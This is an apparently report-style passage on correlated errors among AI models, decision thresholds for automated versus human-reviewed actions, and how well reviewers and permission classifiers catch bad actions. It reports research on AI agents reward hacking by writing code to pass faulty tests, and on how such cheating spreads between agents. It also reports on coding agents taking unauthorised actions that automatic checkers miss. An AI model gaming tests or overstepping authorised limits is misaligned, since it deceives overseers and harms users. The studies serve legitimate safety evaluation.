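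The argument for this gate again relies on multiplying error rates. One pair of models had word error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.4% of the time (0.087 × 0.044). They should agree on a wrong answer even less often, because two models that both misread a name will usually misread it differently. This argument is strong when the answer is free text. But the bank's models can only answer "flag" or "don't flag", so whenever both are wrong, they agree.

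The system saved a lot of work. In the final benchmark of 13,595 fields, each pair of models agreed on more than 85% of the fields it read. On one page that two people had also transcribed by hand, the final word error rate was 0.3%.

Yi's results allow a rough test of the independence assumption. For the full system, Yi multiplies the error rates of all four models, which implies about one wrong field in 27,000. The test page had 380 fields, and two errors remained. The system read the surname Taibout as Taitbout because a hyphen at the end of a line looked like a faded letter. It also missed the accent on Douvillé, which was printed as a dot so faint that it looked like dirt. The comparison is imperfect because the error rates are per word, not per field, and because the people in the system also missed both errors. Still, both errors clearly came from bad print that the models and the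 people all had to read.

Yi also had people check 60 fields that the models had agreed on, and they found no errors. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if 4.9% of all such fields were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors one time in twenty. Yi would need to check about 750 fields and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.4%.

Accepting an entry automatically when the models agree seems sensible for old directories, where a historian can correct a misspelt surname years later. A bank that did the same would also be assuming that agreement means the answer is right, but with much less room for error. It could still send cases to a person when the models disagree.

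### Two out of three in engineering

Engineers have used votes among machines for decades. Typically, three sensors measure the same pressure and the system follows any two that agree, so one broken sensor does no harm. If each sensor fails on 1 occasion in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 occasions in a million.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a technician calibrating them with the same faulty instrument, the vote fails about 102 times in a million. That is 34 times as often as before, although each sensor is just as reliable.

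Redundancy works well against physical wear because identical parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same does not automatically hold for design faults in software. Some engineers hoped to overcome this problem by having separate teams each write their own version of a program, a method called N-version programming.

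Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

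Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, so people who work separately can still make mistakes on the same hard parts.

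Most of these students had only a few months' work experience, and professional teams might have made different mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that reliability calculations for multiple versions have to allow for dependent errors, not that multiple versions are useless. They also mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

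N-version programming was expensive, so people used it mostly in safety-critical work. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with the method again. Three programs from one language model would have a more obvious common cause of shared errors than the students' programs did.

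Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This is a sound use of a comparison, because when two programs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. But agreement doesn't prove that either is right, and if both programs wrongly showed green, the train would go. The bank's rule works the same way. It keeps the account open when the models disagree, but would close it if they all made the mistake of recommending closure.

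### When models see one another's answers

The bank's models answer separately. In many newer systems, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) read and build on each other's work, so one agent's error can also spread to the others.

Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by giving programming problems to 20,111 agents. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, which Vaid counts as cheating.

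When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents of the same kind in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably keep agents that saw it from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

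Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings reduced cheating. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared in a network, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. But a warning had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then still cheated.

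The size of the effect may not carry over to fraud flags. Freezing an account is a different task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A teammate's cheat also gives an agent working code as well as a bad example, so some of the copying may have been for convenience. But the experiments do show that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate what they do together.

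Even moderate influence among the models would make the bank's calculation badly wrong. In the version where the models' errors are independent, the second and third models might instead receive the first model's answer before giving their own. If a flag from the first model changed each of their answers half the time when they would otherwise have cleared the account, each would flag 52.5% of the honest accounts that the first model flagged. All three would then flag 495 × 0.525², or about 136 honest accounts a day instead of 1.2. They would also catch 81 frauds instead of 73, but only 37% of the freezes would be right.

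The bank can avoid this by having each model answer before it sees any other answer and counting only those first answers as votes. The models may exchange arguments afterwards if that helps a reviewer. The bank should also be careful about using past freezes that no investigator has confirmed as examples for its models, because a list of accepted freezes could have much the same effect as Vaid's record of accepted cheats.

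### How to measure shared error and reduce it

The bank can test its panel on accounts whose true status it knows:

1. Draw a random sample of past accounts, and have investigators decide which were fraudulent without seeing the models' answers. A customer who never complained about a freeze is not proof of fraud.
2. Run every model separately on every account and store each answer.
3. Count each model's errors, the errors that each pair shares, and the cases on which all the models are wrong. Do this separately for honest and fraudulent accounts.
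4. Multiply the models' error rates to find how many all-wrong cases independence would predict, and compare that with the real count.
5. Read the files on which all the models failed, look for what the customers have in common, and then test more customers of that kind.

A sample of 1,000 honest accounts is enough to expose shared errors. If the models err independently, the expected number of accounts that all three get wrong is about 0.1, so the bank would probably find none. If customers abroad mislead all three, it would find about 20.

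If the bank found no shared errors in 1,000 honest accounts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 30 wrongful freezes a day. To show that the rate is as low as independence predicts, the bank would have to check about 24,000 honest accounts without finding one shared error. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when lives depend on software, the reliability required is so high that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

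Investigating only the accounts that all three models flag takes less work. Of 200 such accounts, about 3 would be honest if the models' errors were independent, and about 146 if all three models wrongly flagged customers who were abroad. This check measures wrongful freezes directly, but it cannot reveal missed cases.

By counting the unanimous flags, the bank can tell that many are wrong before anyone opens a file. If the models were independent, there would be about 74 unanimous flags a day, but the customers abroad raise the number to 271. The bank estimates that it sees only about 100 frauds a day. If that estimate is about right, at least 171 of the 271 flags must be on honest accounts.

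How often models agree is much less useful. If two of the bank's models made independent errors, they would still agree on 90.5% of honest accounts, mostly because neither would flag them. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, Möller (2026) found that two models agreed on 75.8% of 182 cases. Möller sensibly treats this figure as a measure of consistency, not correctness.

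*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) offers another check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The check gives two models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they certainly share an error. The check misses models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for shared error. A bank could ask its models, in separate queries, whether an account's activity fits fraud and whether it fits a legitimate explanation, but it would have to word the questions so that the correct answer to exactly one is yes.

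Once the bank knows which errors its models share, it can look for a model that gets those cases right. Buying from another company is a weak substitute for this. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors each combined models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues explain why even a lower correlation may achieve little. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

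p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairing a model with a less correlated partner may not reduce how often both are wrong if the partner makes more mistakes of its own. Researchers trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal states of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly.

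The models' accuracy and how much they differ from each other therefore have to be judged together. When Chen combined three models of unequal quality on hard questions, their majority vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below the best of the three. Among models of similar accuracy, a varied group scored an average of 2.7 points higher than repeated answers from the best model.

A different source of data may help more than a different model. All three of the bank's models wrongly flag customers who have moved abroad because transaction records alone don't show the move. Suppose the bank replaces one model with a check that also uses confirmed changes of address, flags only 10% of these customers, and otherwise performs like the old model. Wrongful freezes then fall from 198 to about 20 a day, and the share of freezes that are right rises from 27% to 78%.

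After that, the bank would have to keep investigating a random sample of unanimous flags, as Yi did with the fields where the models agreed. A software update or a new kind of customer can make the models share an error that did not appear in the accounts the bank tested.

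## Setting thresholds for acting, reviewing and doing nothing

When all three of the bank's models flag an account, they are right 98.3% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 27% of the time if customers abroad trigger false flags from all three. Whether the bank should freeze the account in either case depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and on whether a person could check the account first.

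### Deriving the thresholds from costs

Suppose an account is fraudulent with probability p. If the bank does nothing, its expected loss is 600p euros. If it freezes the account, the expected loss is 900(1 − p), because a freeze is a mistake only when the customer is honest. A review costs 18 euros whatever p is, assuming for now that the reviewer is always right. Comparing these costs gives three thresholds:

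- Review is cheaper than doing nothing when 18 < 600p, so when p is above 3%.
- Freezing is cheaper than review when 900(1 − p) < 18, so when p is above 98%.
- If there is no reviewer, freezing is cheaper than doing nothing when 900(1 − p) < 600p, so when p is above 60%.

With a perfect reviewer, the bank should leave accounts below 3% alone, freeze those above 98%, and have a person review those in between. The range from 3% to 98% is the review band. The system acts without review when the probability that it is right exceeds the action threshold, which here is 98%.

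The band is this wide because a review costs much less than either mistake. At 60%, freezing and doing nothing each have an expected cost of 360 euros, 20 times the cost of a review. If a review cost 360 euros or more, the band would disappear. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves the general form of this result for error-free review.

The theory of leaving doubtful cases undecided goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described how best to trade errors against cases a pattern-recognition program declines to classify. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for two possible answers. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the program should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is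 above 1 − c, answer "no" when it is below c, and decline in between. With c = 0.2, the program answers only when that probability is above 80% or below 20%.

This version treats both errors as equally bad. When they aren't, the bank has to set a separate threshold for each by dividing the cost of a review by the cost of that error. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) does this for a program that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. Its illustrative figures give a missed warm day a weight of 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1, so a person should check a prediction of "safe" if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance is above 33%.

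The bank's thresholds are also calculated as if waiting for a reviewer cost nothing. If a tenth of the loss from a fraud occurred during the 20-minute review, a review would cost 18 + 60p euros, and the action threshold would fall from 98% to about 92%. Mistakes by reviewers also narrow the band of cases worth reviewing, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers as less reliable the more cases they receive.

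If the bank has too few reviewers for the whole band, they should take the accounts where a review saves the most, as Yu and colleagues prove. A review saves the most, 342 euros, at a fraud score of 60%. It saves 72 euros at 15% or 90%, so reviewing the highest scores first would use the reviewers' time badly.

### A flag for reviewers is a poor trigger for action

A flag that only sends a case to a person should go off at a low probability, since a false alarm only takes up reading time. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the threshold should be the cost of a review divided by the loss it prevents, which for the bank is 18/600, or 3%.

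The 3% threshold was correct for the flag's original use, but if the bank later connected the flag to the freeze command, it would freeze accounts that have a 97% chance of being honest. Each of these freezes would have an expected cost of 873 euros, compared with 18 euros for leaving the account alone.

The evidence from the previous sections falls into the bands as follows:

| What the bank knows about an account | Probability of fraud | With a perfect reviewer | With no reviewer |
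|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| One model flags it | 15% | Review | Do nothing |
| All three flag it, and customers abroad mislead all three | 27% | Review | Do nothing |
| All three flag it, and their errors are independent | 98.3% | Freeze | Freeze |

Even the best result exceeds the action threshold by only 0.3 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, freezing the 74 accounts that all three models flag each day saves the bank about 220 euros a day compared with reviewing them. If all three models make the same error on customers who are abroad, freezing costs over 173,000 euros a day more than reviewing. Freezing without review is therefore worthwhile only if the bank is about 99.9% sure that its models don't share this error.

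### Choosing how many models must agree

The k in an agreement rule is also a threshold, and the bank can set it from the same costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for panels that approve or reject proposals. If a flag counts as a vote to freeze, the loss from a rule is

(share of fraudulent accounts missed) + κ × (share of honest accounts frozen).

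The weight κ (kappa) is the number of honest accounts per fraudulent one, multiplied by the cost of a wrongful freeze relative to a missed fraud. At the bank it is 99 × 1.5 = 148.5, so wrongly freezing 1% of honest accounts is worse than missing every fraud.

If half of all accounts were fraudulent, κ would be only 1.5. If the models' errors are independent, the bank's best rule is to require two flags to freeze an account when κ is between 0.2 and 34, and three when κ is higher. The right k can therefore change with the fraud rate, even if the models and the cost of each mistake stay the same.

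The table gives the daily cost of each rule in thousands of euros, first if a flag freezes the account and then if it only sends the account to a perfect reviewer. Doing nothing costs 60,000 euros a day.

| Flags needed | Freeze, independent errors | Freeze, customers abroad mislead all | Review, independent errors | Review, customers abroad mislead all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,271 | 956 | 27.3 | 21.0 |
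| 2 | 66.3 | 204 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 194 | 17.6 | 21.1 |

If the models' errors are independent, the best rule for freezing accounts is to require all three flags, and requiring only two costs more than doing nothing. If the models share the error about customers abroad, every freezing rule costs at least three times as much as doing nothing. But when flags only trigger a review, requiring two is best in both situations, so the bank could safely adopt that rule before it knows which situation it is in. At worst, it would need 13 or 14 people to review about 322 accounts a day.

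Li and Hai tested their method on 174,384 votes by 28 language models to approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations from half the items, chose k, and measured the loss on the other half. The figures below are losses multiplied by 100, and rejecting everything would score 100.

| How k was chosen | Average loss |
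|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From the costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| From the costs and the measured correlations | 50.77 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from accounting for costs, which an organisation can do before measuring shared errors. Modelling shared errors contributed the remaining 1.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33).

This split probably understates how much shared errors matter to the bank, because Li and Hai used values of κ between 0.25 and 4, far below 148.5. When κ is high, most of the loss comes from the few honest accounts that all the models flag, and assuming that the models err independently leaves these accounts out. A bank that assumed this would require three flags and expect to lose 17,400 euros a day, but might lose 194,000.

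### When unanimity is weaker evidence than a split vote

If customers abroad trigger false flags from all three models, about 51 accounts a day receive exactly two flags. Almost half of these (24) are fraudulent, compared with 27% of the accounts that receive three flags.

This happens because each model misses a tenth of frauds, so one of the three often fails to flag a fraudulent account. But all three almost always flag a customer who has moved abroad, and for the same reason. The third flag therefore makes it more likely that the account belongs to such a customer.

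Li and Hai show that an extra vote to approve can weaken the evidence for approval when models' errors are more strongly correlated on the cases they should reject than on those they should approve. In one of their calculated examples, with nine models, unanimous approval is weaker evidence than approval by eight. If the models are equally accurate and their errors are equally correlated in both kinds of case, every extra vote strengthens the evidence.

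A rule of the form "at least k flags" can't treat three flags as weaker evidence of fraud than two. The bank can avoid this problem by investigating a sample of accounts with each number of flags, estimating each group's probability of fraud, and comparing those probabilities with its thresholds.

### Are the probabilities right?

Many models give a score instead of a simple flag. The bank can compare that score directly with the action threshold only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of accounts scored 90% are in fact fraudulent. To check this, the bank would group past accounts by score, have investigators establish which were fraudulent, and compare each group's average score with its actual share of fraud. It could then correct the scores to match.

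If scores near the top are five points too high, accounts the bank freezes at a score of 98% are fraudulent only 93% of the time. Each freeze at that score then costs an expected 63 euros, compared with 18 for a review. Wrongly assuming that the three models err independently would cause a far larger calibration error, giving a score of 98.3% instead of 27%.

Brom and Weigang (2026) emphasise in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration describes groups of cases. Errors in different groups can cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found an example in GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They inferred the model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed decisions to a person. The average estimate was 80%, close to the true accuracy of 78%. But in individual groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on some loan applications, to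 27 points too high, on some online comments. The bank should therefore check calibration separately for groups such as customers abroad or newly opened accounts.

Good calibration alone isn't enough. At a bank where 1% of accounts are fraudulent, a model that gave every account a 1% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish the fraudulent accounts from the rest.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether language models can decide when to escalate. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or escalate. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two others, which escalated most cases however accurate the prediction. Neither size nor model family explained the differences. In another test, an error counted as four times as bad as escalating, so the models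 should have escalated below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time, and 87% when the researchers stated this ratio and let the model reason for longer.

Newer models may do better, but the bank has little reason to rely on them for this, because once it has a calibrated probability, one line of ordinary code can compare it with 98%.

Very high and very low thresholds are the hardest to apply accurately. Yu and colleagues trained an extra program to predict when their river model would be wrong. It ranked days by risk slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but using it cost 0.567 per day, against 0.416 for the model's confidence, where a review costs 1. The program had to identify risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 days. The bank's action threshold requires similar precision, because it separates accounts with a 2% chance of being honest from those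 with a 3% chance.

Some cases also need a person because they are unlike anything in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes these from ambiguous cases, in which the known evidence points both ways. A review band catches ambiguous cases but can miss unfamiliar ones, because a model may give them confident scores. Yu and colleagues added a check that set the risk of error to at least 50% whenever a day's measurements were far from the training data. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, the check flagged every day at all of them. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of those stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and there were always enough of them.

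### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Suppose the bank tries many thresholds on past cases and picks the lowest one at which 98% of freezes were correct. Some thresholds will have reached 98% by luck, so the accuracy on new cases will often be lower. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that allows for this. They used it on language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer:

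1. Collect people's judgements on a few hundred cases, and record the model's answer and confidence for each.
2. Start with a very strict confidence threshold and count how often the model disagrees with people above it.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement, which is higher than the observed rate because the sample is small.
4. Lower the threshold step by step and stop before this limit exceeds the target.

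One test of a method for setting thresholds used summaries of online posts. The target was 90% agreement with people, with a 90% chance of meeting it. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target 90.8% of the time and answered 55.7% of cases. When the threshold was chosen by observed accuracy alone, with GPT-4 as the judge, 57.7% of cases were answered, but the target was met only 47.5% of the time. The guarantee therefore reduced coverage by only two percentage points.

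Jung and colleagues pass doubtful cases from cheap models to stronger ones, and leave a case unanswered if the strongest model's confidence is still too low. An organisation can send the unanswered cases to people. Passing a case to another model helps only if that model gets it right. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the errors that two cheap models made most confidently. Over 85% of the language models' verdicts on the same items repeated those errors. Passing cases from the cheap models to the language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model.

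The guarantee holds only if the cases used to set the threshold are drawn in the same way as the cases that follow. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this, using texts from different chatbots to set the threshold and to test it, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. Brom and Weigang found much worse failures. They set a threshold for Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options, so that it would be right on 95% of the English requests it handled alone. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. Ordinary typing mistakes were also enough to make a threshold miss its target. A change in the base rate of fraud could have the same effect at the bank.

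The method's guarantee is also limited because Jung and colleagues measure agreement with the majority of human raters. That seems reasonable for preferences, but whether an account is fraudulent is a matter of fact, and a model could agree with the bank's reviewers 98% of the time while repeating their mistakes. The bank would need to compare the model's outputs with the results of investigated cases.

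The promise also applies to the average of all automatic decisions. If the bank froze 900 accounts with a 99.5% chance of fraud and 100 with an 85% chance, about 98% of the freezes would be correct. But each of the 100 doubtful freezes would have an expected cost of 135 euros, so a person should have reviewed them.

The bank could show with 95% confidence that at least 98% of unanimous flags are right by investigating 149 of them and finding no errors. But even if the models' errors were independent, 1.7% of the flags would be wrong, so the bank would pass this test only 8% of the time. A test that allows some errors would typically require around 4,000 investigated flags, or nearly two months of reviewing every unanimous flag. That would cost about 220 euros a day in lost savings, which is still cheap for finding out whether the flags meet the 98% standard.

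### Separate thresholds for mild and severe actions

Freezing an account is not the only thing software can do. Suppose the bank could hold a single payment instead, which would prevent 500 of the 600 euros lost to a fraud and cost an honest customer 20 euros in inconvenience. If no reviewer were available, for example at night, the cheapest choices would be:

| Probability of fraud | Cheapest choice with no reviewer |
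|---|---|
| Below 4% | Do nothing |
| 4% to 90% | Hold the payment |
| Above 90% | Freeze the account |

Adding the milder step raises the threshold for a freeze from 60% to 90%, because a freeze now has to be better than a hold, not just doing nothing. It also makes a single model useful without a reviewer. Holding payments on all 585 accounts that one model flags would bring the day's total cost to 24,900 euros, compared with 60,000 for doing nothing and 451,500 for freezing the accounts.

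For more severe actions, the required probability soon becomes impossible to verify. If a mistaken action cost 100,000 euros and a review still cost 18 euros, the action threshold would be 99.982%. The bank would have to investigate about 17,000 cases without finding an error to show that it had reached this level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a simpler rule: an AI agent should ask a person before any irreversible action or any action above a spending limit, however confident the agent is. This rule will sometimes waste a reviewer's time, but it doesn't depend on an unverifiable probability.

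*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different calculation, in which errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. In its examples, an agent should take 78% of its actions without review when the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of a review. The share falls to 8% when the harm is four-fifths of that cost, and to zero when it is greater. The calculation gives only the share of actions to review, so an organisation still needs probabilities to choose which to review.

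A system's good record with mild actions is not evidence that it will handle severe ones well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening an agent's authority separately for each class of action, using only evidence from that class. If the bank had made a thousand well-judged payment holds, most at probabilities around 50%, it would still know little about whether its scores are accurate at 98%.

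### When people dispute the costs or others bear them

The bank's figure of 900 euros for a wrongful freeze is a judgement. A customer who misses a rent payment might put it much higher, and a fraud manager might put it lower. The bank can check which decisions depend on the exact amount. A cost between 300 and 3,000 euros puts the action threshold between 94% and 99.4%. Across that range, accounts at 15% or 27% would still go to a reviewer. The decision changes only for the unanimous vote with independent errors, which gives 98.3%. The bank should freeze that account if a wrongful freeze costs less than about 1,080 euros and review it if it costs more.

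This kind of check is easy if the probability and the costs stay separate. *CATWAY* (2026), which studies when robots should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse, estimates confidence without reference to costs, so the operator can change the costs without retraining anything. If the bank trained a model directly to output "freeze" or "don't freeze", the 900 euros would be hidden inside the model, and customers would find that figure much harder to challenge.

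Sometimes nobody can put a price on a review or a mistake. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a method that sets a maximum error rate for automatic decisions and automates as many cases as that limit allows, without requiring a price for a review. A limit such as "no more than 2% of freezes may be wrong" is easier to debate in public than a cost in euros. But choosing the limit still involves a judgement about costs, and because the limit applies to an average, many easy cases can keep the overall error rate below it even when some freezes are much more likely to be wrong.

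Costs that fall on outsiders are a more serious problem, because an organisation can leave them out without noticing. Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the bank 50 euros in call-centre time and the customer bears the other 850. If the bank counts only its own costs and has no reviewers, its threshold for freezing falls from 60% to under 8%. It would then freeze every account that a single model flags. Its own daily costs would fall from 60,000 euros to 30,750, so the system would look successful, but 495 honest customers would lose a total of 420,750 euros a day.

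*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar conflict over donated kidneys in the United States, nearly 30% of which are never transplanted. Offering a kidney outside the normal waiting-list order may save it, but patients higher on the list lose their turn. The researchers gave the harm of bypassing those patients needlessly half the weight of the harm of risking a usable kidney. With that weight, their system recommends leaving the normal order when there is less than a two-thirds chance that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. They also show how the results change with other weights, so people who disagree with theirs can see the effect of choosing a different one.

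Their system makes a recommendation only when a 99% confidence interval for this chance lies entirely on one side of the threshold. It settled 93.5% of cases and set aside the other 6.5% for further review. In the study, a more complex model stood in for that review. The bank could apply the same test to its unanimous votes by freezing accounts only if the whole interval lay above 98%. That would protect customers from an imprecise estimate, but the threshold itself could still be wrong if it ignored the harm a freeze does to them.

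## How often human reviewers catch wrong decisions, and how to improve it

The bank's review band runs from 3% to 98% only if its reviewers never make mistakes. In practice, reviewers miss many wrong proposals, so the bank needs to know what share they catch before it decides which cases to send them.

### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an unusually direct measurement of how often human reviewers catch wrong decisions. It describes an experiment that compared two modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing programs and running commands. In manual mode, the agent asks the user's permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier checks each command, lets safe ones run and blocks risky ones.

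A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

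The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. A system that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Testers stopped only 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so those commands seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they reject 39% of its plans, which describe what the agent intends to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the high approval rate for prompts to approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop paying close attention to them.

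Anthropic had an interest in the experiment's result, because it sells the product and was about to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work. Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier each blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work, Anthropic found that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

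These limits make it risky to apply the 13.6% to other kinds of work, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the testers and the classifier.

### Why an automatic check can also fail

The same classifier did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a stress test using 128 requests that were clear about the goal but vague about its limits. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason was that it allowed edits to files inside the project without running the classifier, and these made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

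In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the 128 requests on newer versions of three products. The automatic checkers approved 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one request, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit.

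The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again. The checkers wrongly approved 8–26% of them, down from 67–92%, and also blocked fewer authorised actions. Switching to a stronger model had not consistently helped.

The two tests measured different abilities. Anthropic's planted commands looked dangerous to any reader, whereas most of the actions in the stress test were wrong only because of a limit that nobody had stated. Anthropic found a milder form of the same weakness in 52 real cases where its agent overstepped. The classifier missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A person might be better at guessing unstated limits in her own project, but Yang and colleagues did not test people. At the bank, neither a reviewer nor a classifier can reliably enforce a rule such as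 "never freeze an account on the day the rent is due" unless somebody has written it down.

People sometimes do at least as well as an automatic check. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. The results imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven, while a model that reviewed the actions automatically blocked about 54%. This difference could be due to chance. But 60% is far above 13.6%, perhaps because Yan's sessions were short and more than a third of the actions were wrong.

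### Deferring to the machine

Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence of automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each image came with a category for how suspicious it looked, supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

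| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers simulated the AI system, so these figures do not transfer directly to practice.

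AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study in which ten readers judged mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers that the tool failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% alone and 39% with the tool. But when the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without it. They seem to have questioned the tool's marks but relied on it when it marked nothing. The study was small, with only 14 cancers that the tool missed. Reviewers at the bank have even less chance of catching a missed case, because they see only files that a model has flagged.

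*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people reading brain scans, found that very experienced readers were less influenced by false AI markings than inexperienced readers. The false markings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the markings.

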